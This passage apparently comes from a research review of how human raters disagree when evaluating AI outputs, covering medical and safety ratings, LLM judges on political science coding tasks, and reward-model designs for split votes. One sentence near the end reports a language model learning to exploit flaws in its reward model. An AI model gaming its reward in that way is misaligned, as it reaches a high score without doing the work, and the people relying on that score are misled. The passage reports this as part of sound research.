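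The effect is clear, but the uncertainty labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying context would leave most of it in place. The study also compared different questions; it did not add the missing facts to the same questions and have physicians grade the answers again. Nearly all the cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so an unknown part of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline sample a second time gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

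Assigning specialists might not help much either. Physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own apparent specialty as on others. This is a weak test, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they received.

### Safety rules and the values behind them

Misread instructions, unclear rules and conflicting values all affect safety ratings, but the label "unsafe" looks the same whichever of them led to it. Oesterling and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart without asking raters to explain their ratings, since explanations take time and may not match how people decide.

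The researchers used the DICES safety ratings. A language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim or a follow-up question from the model. For each rater, the researchers then fitted a short list of rules that predicted the rater's labels, for instance that a reply is unsafe if two particular concepts occur together. They did the same for the expert labels and looked for rules that were in a rater's list but not in the experts' list. To test the method, they instructed one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference.

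Some DICES raters misread the task. They were told to judge the model's reply, but they marked conversations as unsafe when the user said something harmful and the model answered safely. Clearer instructions would remove this disagreement without losing useful information. Other raters objected when the model asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, although the experts considered these questions safe. The raters' objection was reasonable, because such questions can invite the user to continue and the rule did not cover them.

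Differences between groups of raters look more like differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The model replied kindly, talked about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. Raters with a college degree objected, and raters with less education did not. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused these differences. The fitted rules describe what raters react to, but cannot show whether the raters hold different values or expect different consequences.

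It is also hard to tell an unclear rule from a conflict of values. Oesterling and colleagues discuss a principle that AI outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to choose whose idea of freedom or equality applies. Similarly, a new rule allowing the model to change the subject, as it did in the earlier example, would make the ratings agree, but raters who think a model should challenge harmful remarks would just have to follow it. If ratings agree after a rule change, the raters may now understand the task, or the developer may have overruled some of them.

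### How much of the disagreement is error

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for preserving disagreement. It accepts that sloppy work and misunderstood instructions cause some of it, but warns that treating all disagreement as error loses the variety of human values that preference data could capture. It relies partly on the figures from Zhang and colleagues, which it takes to show that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. That study had no way to detect careless ratings, so the true share could be higher.

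*VariErr NLI* gives more direct evidence because its annotators reviewed their own labels. They stood by 89% of the 1,933 labels they had explained. Dropping the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Error therefore accounted for a good part of the disagreement, but a lot remained among labels that annotators still defended. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised alpha further, to 0.69, but this can remove sound, unusual readings along with the mistakes.

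These figures are weak evidence about ordinary outputs, because the items came from a set chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The annotators also saw one another's explanations before they reconsidered, so some may have changed their minds because they read a good argument rather than because they noticed a slip.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and leaned towards the view that disagreement reflects perspective. Annotators were less likely to withdraw a label on an ambiguous item than on a clear one, which suggests they thought their readings were defensible. How often people withdrew labels depended strongly on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign of stable individual viewpoints, but it could equally mean that some annotators were more careless at the start or readier to admit a mistake later, and four annotators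 are too few to tell which. The paper's practical advice holds either way. It recommends spending money on clearer items and instructions if the items cause most of the disagreement, and recording who gave each label and keeping the full distribution if stable differences between people cause it.

Annotators' inconsistency with themselves could account for more of the disagreement than either side allows. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. That rate would be enough to produce all the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians. The physicians may well be more consistent than annotators on other tasks, but until someone measures their consistency, their disagreement is not good evidence that their medical opinions differ.

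A developer can run a small test of why raters disagree before sending contested outputs to reviewers. Asking some of the same raters again, first without and then with the other raters' reasons, would show which labels they change on their own, which they change in response to an argument, and which they continue to defend. Only the last group needs a policy decision, and even those disagreements may come from a missing fact or a vague request.

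## Whether automated judges err more where people disagree

The concentration claim is that automated judges make more errors on contested outputs, the ones people disagree about. The reasoning is that whatever divides people, such as a vague rule or a missing fact, might also mislead a judge. However, most studies score judges against the same human labels they use to measure disagreement, which makes judges look worse on contested outputs even if they make no more mistakes there.

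### Fourteen coding tasks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published political science studies. One task asked whether a United Nations speech presented climate change as a security threat, and another whether a sentence from a party manifesto used moral language. For each task, the researchers drew 100 texts at random from the original study's collection and wrote a codebook that defined the concept and gave rules for applying it. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, then used the codebook to label every text. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases. The models applied written rules to texts, as an automated judge does, although the texts were not AI outputs.

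Agreement among the three human coders varied widely by task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for spotting attacks on an opponent in campaign messages, but −0.02, no better than chance, for spotting emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. In the seven tasks where alpha was above 0.4, the coders' agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and their agreement with every model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, the coders' agreement with each other averaged 0.28, and their agreement with the same models was between 0.29 and 0.44.

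Nakamura and colleagues held out one coder at a time to see which texts caused the disagreement. They counted a text as clear if the other two coders agreed on it and as ambiguous otherwise, then checked how often each model matched the held-out coder. In the more reliable tasks, the models' average agreement with that coder was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, it was 0.81 and 0.65.

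The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the three coders, who were PhD students. In the more reliable tasks, the Gini impurity of the 13 models' labels averaged 0.075 where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. Crowd workers also tended to disagree more on the texts that divided the coders. When 165 workers each labelled 20 texts from one task, the Gini impurity of their labels was 0.27 where the coders agreed and 0.37 where they split.

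One of these texts is a speech about the Maldives that describes climate change as a threat to the survival of the country's people. The codebook listed threats to survival as a borderline case of "security" framing, so a careful reader could label the speech either way.

In a further experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested whether clearer rules would help. They took a task about advice to American presidents during Cold War crises and rewrote its codebook with sharper definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, several reaching 0.54 to 0.64, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

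The coders had written the new rules and had already labelled the texts once, which may have inflated their improvement. The crowd workers give a fairer test because the researchers assigned them at random to the old or new codebook. On the same 20 texts, Gini impurity among the workers was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the three coders was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer codebook made people more consistent, but this experiment does not establish that it made their labels more accurate.

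### Why agreement falls without extra errors

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the models' disagreement with people reflects ambiguity in the texts or the rules rather than errors specific to the models. Lower agreement between judges and raters on disputed outputs is weak evidence of error, because even a judge that always gives the majority's answer disagrees with every rater in the minority. If raters split 70–30 on an output, no judge can match a randomly chosen rater more than 70% of the time.

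The table extends this to other splits. The majority answer counts as correct, and the table compares a judge that always gives that answer with one that gives the minority answer 10% of the time. The last column shows how often another person from the same pool would match the rater.

| Split in the pool | Judge with no errors | Judge with 10% errors | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 95% | 86% | 90.5% |
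| 70–30 | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The judge in the third column is equally reliable at 95–5 and at 70–30, yet its agreement with individual raters is 20 percentage points lower at 70–30. Its errors lower that agreement by nine points at 95–5, by four points at 70–30 and not at all at 50–50. Agreement with individual raters is therefore least sensitive to error where raters are most divided, which is also where the concentration claim predicts the most errors.

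The same reasoning applies to the figure of 0.66. When two coders split on a yes-or-no text, the third must agree with one and disagree with the other. The two coders match the third only half the time on average, so a model that matches the third 66% of the time does better. This comparison favors the model, because the researchers chose texts on which the two coders disagreed. If the wider pool of coders splits 70–30 on a text, a fourth coder would match the third 58% of the time, still below the models' average.

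A judge that always gave the majority answer would score 0.66 if the pools behind the ambiguous texts split 66–34 on average, so the observed score of 0.66 is compatible with no errors. But if those pools split 80–20, an error-free judge would score 0.80, and a score of 0.66 would mean that the models gave the minority answer on about 23% of the texts. Three coders per text are too few to distinguish these cases.

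Weak judges can look acceptable when people disagree enough. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that if two people give different labels, adding a random third label cannot reduce agreement any further. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. A model that answered at random began to pass this test when human agreement fell below 0.1.

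### Tests with a known right answer

A clean test of whether automated judges err more where people disagree requires an answer key that does not depend on the raters. It also requires several human ratings per item, so that a researcher can count the judge's errors at each level of disagreement.

Without an answer key, a mismatch between a model's label and a human's may be the human's mistake. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked cases where a model's label differed from the annotators'. The mismatch was not a model error in 10 of 35 cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o.

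Expert labels do not always solve this problem. Nakamura and colleagues asked political scientists with relevant expertise to label 20 texts from each of two tasks. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed least, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed most. These figures are rough because one task had only two experts and the other had three. They still suggest that one expert's label would be a poor standard for judging answers on the most contested texts.

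When a task has known right answers, they can reveal mistakes that two people share. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had LLM judges score whether two records referred to the same thing, using pairs whose correct answers were known. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.902, but their average score was wrongly high for 17.3% of the pairs that did not match. The study is less useful for testing whether judges err more where people disagree, because the annotators disagreed on few pairs.

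The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues had an answer key and several human raters per sentence. The AI rater and the human majority were both less accurate on the sentences where the AI rater was least confident. This is indirect evidence that automated judges err more where people disagree, because the study sorted sentences by the AI rater's confidence rather than by human disagreement.

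Disagreement between automated judges can also reveal errors without an answer key. If a question has a definite answer and two judges disagree about whether a response is correct, one of them must be wrong. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges and two people marked answers to riddles from different cultures. The people disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, 8.4 times the rate on the answers where the judges agreed. The judges therefore disagreed more often on the answers that divided people, and each of their disagreements includes an error if the riddle has a definite answer.

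The same logic gives a minimum error rate for the models in the political science tasks. If a text has one correct label and the models split into two sides, at least one side must be wrong, so the share of models that are wrong is at least the share on the smaller side. On texts that split the coders in the more reliable tasks, the models' Gini impurity of 0.250 implies that at least 15% of them were wrong on average.

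The corresponding minimum error rate for unanimous texts is about 4%, but the coders' shared label allows a direct estimate. The three coders were unanimous on 565 of the 700 texts in the more reliable tasks. The models' average agreement of 0.89 on clear texts includes some texts on which the held-out coder was the only dissenter. Without those texts, the models agreed with the unanimous coders about 93% of the time, so their error rate was about 7% if the coders were right.

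An error rate of at least 15%, against about 7%, is evidence that errors are concentrated in the contested texts, if those texts have right answers. The gap may be larger, because the 15% minimum leaves out errors that most of the models share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that such errors are common, with an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of the ten judges they studied.

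If the contested texts have no right answers, the models only chose different acceptable readings, and the 15% is not an error rate. The claim that automated judges err more where people disagree is therefore best supported on tasks where people disagree but a right answer exists.

### Errors where people agree

Even when errors are more frequent on contested items, many can still occur on items where people agree. Elangovan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet label sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, two datasets that also supplied most of the ChaosNLI items. Five people had already labelled each pair. The model is now old, but the study shows how one judge's errors were distributed.

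| Human agreement | MNLI: share of items | MNLI: judge matched majority | SNLI: share of items | SNLI: judge matched majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 58% | 89% | 55% | 80% |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 78% | 28% | 76% |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 61% | 15% | 61% |

The mismatch rate rises as human agreement falls, from 11% to 39% on MNLI and from 20% to 39% on SNLI. But unanimous items are so numerous that a reviewer who checked only the items people disagreed on would miss about 35% of all mismatches on MNLI and 47% on SNLI. The MNLI figures are for the half of the test that covers the same kinds of text as its training data.

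Elangovan and colleagues focus instead on how the judge's agreement with the human majority compares with people's agreement with each other. Over all MNLI items, the judge's alpha was slightly higher, at 0.72 against 0.70. On the unanimous items, the judge scored lower, at 0.83 against 1.00, while on the most contested items it scored 0.33 higher than people did. They conclude that noisy labels create an illusion that judges match the human majority. However, this pattern is partly a result of how the items were selected, because people agree perfectly on items chosen for unanimity and a judge can't score higher than that.

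The 39% mismatch rate on the most contested items also overstates how often the judge is wrong, because the majority label on these items is unreliable. In ChaosNLI, a larger group of annotators overturned 25% to 32% of three-to-two majorities, so a judge that always agreed with the larger group would have mismatched the original majority on that same share of items.

The actual figure of 61% implies that the judge probably departed from the larger group's majority on about 19% to 28% of the most contested items, assuming that each item has two plausible answers and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the errors in the old labels. On unanimous items, the corresponding rates were 11% and 20%. Errors were still somewhat more common on contested items, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in raw mismatch rates.

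A judge can also often be wrong on items that people agree on. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to label how chatbots reply when a user challenges their answer. One label recorded whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Two experts independently labelled 100 replies and agreed on this label for 69 of them. The judge matched their shared label on only 31 of those 69 replies (44.9%).

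Most of these mismatches were about degree. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four options into keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched the experts' consensus 85.2% of the time. On the study's other labels, such as whether the chatbot apologised, it matched their consensus in 84% to 96% of cases. The judge apparently used a different threshold from both experts for deciding whether a claim had been maintained or modified. Human disagreement would not reveal this fault on the 69 replies, because the experts agreed on all of them.

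Ratings that vary little between people are useful for finding such faults. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.967. If a judge's scores differ substantially from ratings like these, disagreement among people probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether judges hesitate on contested outputs

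An automated judge might show that people disagree about an output by declaring a tie or declining to choose. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the preference data from which they drew their ten categories of disagreement. They gave a judge pairs of answers with a standard prompt that allows ties, and recorded how often it declared a winner.

| How the annotators voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
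|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when the annotators diverged as when they agreed. It picked far fewer winners when most annotators saw a tie, so it was not simply avoiding ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked somewhat fewer winners on diverging pairs, but this difference disappeared when people had strong, opposite preferences. The judge could often recognise when two answers were similar in quality, but it did not call a tie when people strongly disagreed about which answer was better.

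Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal evaluator would rate diverging pairs as ties. This is debatable, because three of four annotators may prefer the same answer in a diverging pair, and a judge that picks that answer has correctly predicted the majority. The results therefore show that the judge's choice of a winner gave reviewers little warning that people disagreed, but not that the judge made more errors on these pairs.

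The judge also showed consistent preferences on some contested pairs. When annotators disagreed over a potentially harmful request and only one answer complied, the judge chose that answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers refused, it favoured those that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of their comparisons.

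The judge showed a similar preference when a request was unclear. It gave answers that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for answers that asked the user for clarification. Both strategies are reasonable, but a benchmark that uses this judge will penalise a developer whose model asks for clarification.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge scores answers to real user requests. They trained a model to predict how much people's ratings of an answer would vary, applied it to answers from five leading models, and read the 50 requests with the highest predicted disagreement. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Another eight requests were underspecified. In six of these, a model asked for clarification, and its answer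 lost in five.

The numbers are small, the requests were chosen for being extreme, and the disagreement was predicted by a model rather than measured among raters. Most people might also prefer the compliant answers. But the judge's preference for them is so consistent that it does not need case-by-case review. If a developer wants its model to refuse such requests, a rule in the judge's rubric could correct all 21 verdicts at once, much as the revised codebook did for the Cold War texts.

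A study of legal reasoning found more hesitation. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models 220 US Supreme Court opinions and asked 14 questions about each. One question was whether the opinion favoured following the text of a law or its purpose. The models could choose either side or answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three annotators with legal training had answered the same questions with the same options.

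Every model chose "unknown" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Seven of the ten models most often differed from an annotator by answering "unknown" where the annotator had taken a side. The other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, most often differed by taking the opposite side.

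The annotators' use of "unknown" complicates this result. When three people give three different answers to a question with three options, one of them must have chosen "unknown". The models may therefore have been responding to the same lack of evidence in the opinion as that annotator, rather than to the likelihood that people would disagree. This may not matter much for choosing what to review, since "unknown" answers would still point to questions with less human consensus.

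Declining to choose a side also meant different things in the two studies. A tie means the two answers are equally good, which may not be true of a pair that sharply divides people. "Unknown" means the evidence does not settle the question. The legal study used newer models too, so the difference in results could come from the models, the task or the wording. Giving one judge both options on the same contested pairs would help separate these explanations.

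A judge's uncertainty can also show up as inconsistent answers when it labels the same text repeatedly. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven of their models ten times on each text, with settings that allowed the answers to vary. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that split the coders and 11% of those on which they agreed. Two other models showed the same pattern, but four showed no clear difference. Google's Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only 2% of the texts that split the coders, so a reviewer who checked only the texts where its label changed would have missed nearly all of them.

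## How reward models score outputs that divide people

A judge can answer "tie" or "unknown" if its prompt allows it, but a reward model must give every answer a number, and training uses that number whether or not people would agree with it. If raters are divided over two answers, an ordinary reward model can reflect this only in the difference between the two scores.

### One score gap and four votes

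The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A, with score $r_A$, to answer B, with score $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss. If $d = r_A - r_B$ is the gap, the loss on one pair is

$$L(d) = -\big[\,c\,\ln \sigma(d) + (1-c)\,\ln(1-\sigma(d))\,\big],$$

where the label $c$ is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. With a soft label, $c$ is the share of raters who preferred A.

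Suppose three of four raters prefer A. The majority label sets $c$ to 1, while the soft label sets it to 0.75.

| Gap $d$ | Predicted share preferring A | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.26 |

With the majority label, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training on this pair alone would widen the gap without limit. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops and the same network must also score thousands of other pairs. With the soft label, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.75$, which is zero at $d = \ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Beyond that point, a wider gap raises the loss from the dissenting vote by more than it lowers the loss from the other three. Training on the four votes as separate examples has the same effect,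 because their average loss equals the soft-label loss.

A soft label therefore lets the gap reflect a split vote, but unanimous raters can produce the same gap. If four raters split two to two, $c$ is 0.5 and the best gap is zero. The best gap is also zero if all four call the pair a tie and the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer. A single score per answer can't show whether the raters disagreed or all called the pair a tie.

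Training labels can contain the same confusion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Annotators had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero for a tie. The developers kept the three ratings closest to each other, discarded the pair if these still spanned more than two points, and rounded their average. The label "A = B" can therefore only arise when two people slightly prefer one answer and the third slightly prefers the other. The developers left these pairs out of reward-model training. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends collecting finer-grained annotations, partly so that researchers can study real ties separately.

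### Whether a small gap reveals a dispute

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on 500 unseen pairs from each of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained their own models from Llama 3 8B, some on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and others to predict the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. For each kind, they trained some models on combined labels and others on every individual annotation. On MultiPref they also tested two larger reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion).

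The reward model trained on combined labels scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points apart when most called the pair a tie. When raters disagreed on the winner, the average gap was 1.22 points, or 1.34 if there were strong preferences on both sides. The model therefore favored one answer almost as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

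Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a small score gap could identify diverging pairs, where people had strong opposing preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random diverging pair above a random agreed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The single-score models reached only 0.40 to 0.49. Training on every vote did not help, even though it gave the models the same information as the soft label.

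Small score gaps probably failed as a warning because people often disagree strongly about very different answers, such as a refusal and a full reply, and reward models tend to score such answers differently. Nemotron's AUROC of 0.40 still contains some information, since treating a *large* gap as the warning would have given 0.60. But a developer would need examples of known disputes to discover that the signal is reversed.

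### Predicting a distribution of scores

Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict how people's scores for an answer would vary. Their mean–variance model works in four steps.

1. For each answer, the network predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which define a bell curve of the scores that different people would give.
2. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$. The correlation $\rho$ allows for people judging similar answers alike. During training, it equals the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.
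3. Fixed cut-offs convert the difference into votes. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference. The area under the curve in each region gives the predicted share of that vote.
4. Training brings the predicted shares closer to the actual ones, using a measure of mismatch called KL divergence.

This model can separate the two cases that look the same under a single score. If the mean difference is zero and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is instead 3, it predicts only 13% ties, with 31% of raters strongly preferring A and 31% strongly preferring B. To find disputes, Zhang and colleagues look for low values of $|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 other examples.

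Their second design is a five-way classifier, which needs separate ratings for each answer and so works only on HelpSteer2. It predicts what share of raters would give an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and training compares these shares with the real ratings. Of two answers, the one with the higher expected rating counts as better. The disagreement score is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s. An answer that 30% of people would rate 1 and 30% would rate 5 scores 0.09, while one that everybody would rate 3 scores zero. The formula also gives zero when half would choose 2 and half would choose 4, so it misses disagreements that don't reach both ends of the scale.

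In the table, accuracy is how often the reward model favored the answer that a rater chose.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Older mean–variance model | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| New mean–variance model | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
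| Five-way classifier | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The older mean–variance model ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and it was much less accurate. The new model detected disputes somewhat better than chance without losing accuracy, but even an AUROC of 0.65 is low for choosing what to review. In about 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences on both sides. If the warning scores for these pairs and for the rest followed bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who checked the 15% of pairs with the highest scores would find about 28% of the strongly disputed ones, compared with 15% in a random selection of the same size.

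### Why choices alone do not fix the variance

These results date from 2025 and rest on a base model from 2024. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why a mean–variance model may learn a poor variance when its data record only which answer won. Such a model predicts that

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

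where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If the means are 20 and 10 and both standard deviations are 10, A also wins 76% of the time. No number of extra comparisons can reveal which version is right.

This problem alone would not prevent a search for contested outputs, because multiplying every spread by ten does not change their order. But in experiments by Fang and colleagues, the learned spread was strongly correlated with the learned mean, so it added little to the score. The cut-offs used by Zhang and colleagues already fix the scale, since multiplying everything by ten would predict far fewer ties. These cut-offs work only if raters report ties and how strong their preferences are.

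Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two "anchors", which are yes-or-no labels on a single answer. One records whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

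The two probabilities are enough to find the mean and standard deviation. For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

The anchor labels in the experiments came from the Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek models acting as a judge. For reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Some of that gain may come from information about answer quality from the stronger models, which the versions without anchors did not receive. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower than an ordinary Bradley–Terry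 model with soft labels, at 58.2% against 59.3%.

The anchors also weakened the correlation between mean and spread, but this does not show that the spread now measures human disagreement. Each anchor label reflects one AI system's score for an answer, and the reward model may predict a large spread because that score is hard to guess. Anchor labels from several people per answer would measure human disagreement more directly.

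### Scores with more than one peak

A bell curve has a single peak, so it fits poorly when half the raters love an answer and the other half hate it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing the shape of the score distribution in advance. Their model starts with random noise and refines it into a score over ten steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. A language model's representation of the prompt and answer guides the refinement. Repeating the process 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster in several places.

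Human ratings often look clustered too. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24.3% had both low and high ratings. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since each answer had only a few ratings.

Wang and colleagues counted how often their model's scores for an answer fell into separate groups. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The trend for correctness ratings was nearly identical.

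The trend is clear, but many multi-peaked scores are false alarms. Together, these percentages imply that about 53% of the answers with multi-peaked scores had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43.5% of all answers. For helpfulness, the predicted distributions were closer to the human ones than a single distribution for all answers was, but for correctness the single distribution did better on two of three measures.

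The model's spread was more useful for finding its own doubtful decisions. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the model agreed with the reference answer 80.8% of the time. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers' scores overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%. These figures imply that the model was about 64% accurate on the comparisons they set aside, which contained 57% of its errors. Overlap is therefore a good warning signal, but it is based on the model's own scores, and people may agree about many of the comparisons it flags.

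Using the spread to choose between answers helped much less. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's average score to favor answers whose scores varied less. This raised accuracy at picking the best answer from a set by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

### Averaging votes or giving disputed pairs less weight

Most developers still train single-score reward models, so they have to decide how to handle split votes. They can average the votes into a soft label, which takes every vote into account. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on contested inputs. It hypothesizes that the same is true of reward models but does not test this.

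Fang and colleagues found some evidence that training with soft labels makes a reward model's predicted probabilities more accurate. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref with soft labels and with majority labels, then compared the predicted probabilities with the outcomes on PPE-P. The average squared error was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels, while always predicting 50% would give 0.25. On RewardBench, however, majority labels gave a slightly lower error, so the advantage of soft labels may depend on the test. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model. With majority labels, quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, although they measured quality by another reward model's score.

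*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives disputed pairs less weight. It mainly uses methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly with a Bradley–Terry-style loss and needs no separate reward model. The procedure estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely true preference for each pair, and removes pairs it infers to be ties. It then weights the remaining pairs by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Votes for a tie do not reduce this weight, because an indifferent annotator does not oppose anyone.

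If all annotators are equally reliable, a five-to-zero vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, so the disputed pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one. Huang and colleagues also tried weights of 1 and 0.03 for these votes, which nearly remove close votes from training, and found no improvement over ordinary DPO.

For Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref, the full procedure raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% with the weights alone and 37.5% with only the other steps, so most of the gain came from inferring new labels and removing ties. The procedure classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, so it handles many disputed pairs by dropping them.

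Huang and colleagues assume that each pair of answers has one true preference, which they treat as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. This could make someone with stable but unusual tastes look unreliable. If most annotators like long answers, a person who consistently prefers short ones will often disagree with the inferred preference, and the procedure will give that person's judgments less weight even on pairs where length is not at issue.

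### Dropping disputed samples

Before training starts, dataset builders often drop samples that annotators disagree on. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports removing about 10% of samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, though it acknowledges that such differences can reflect subjectivity as well as misunderstanding. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 15% of samples because annotators reached no consensus. These rules make the remaining data look more consistent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports annotator agreement of 0.89 (weighted kappa) and attributes it partly to the removal of outlying ratings and disputed samples.

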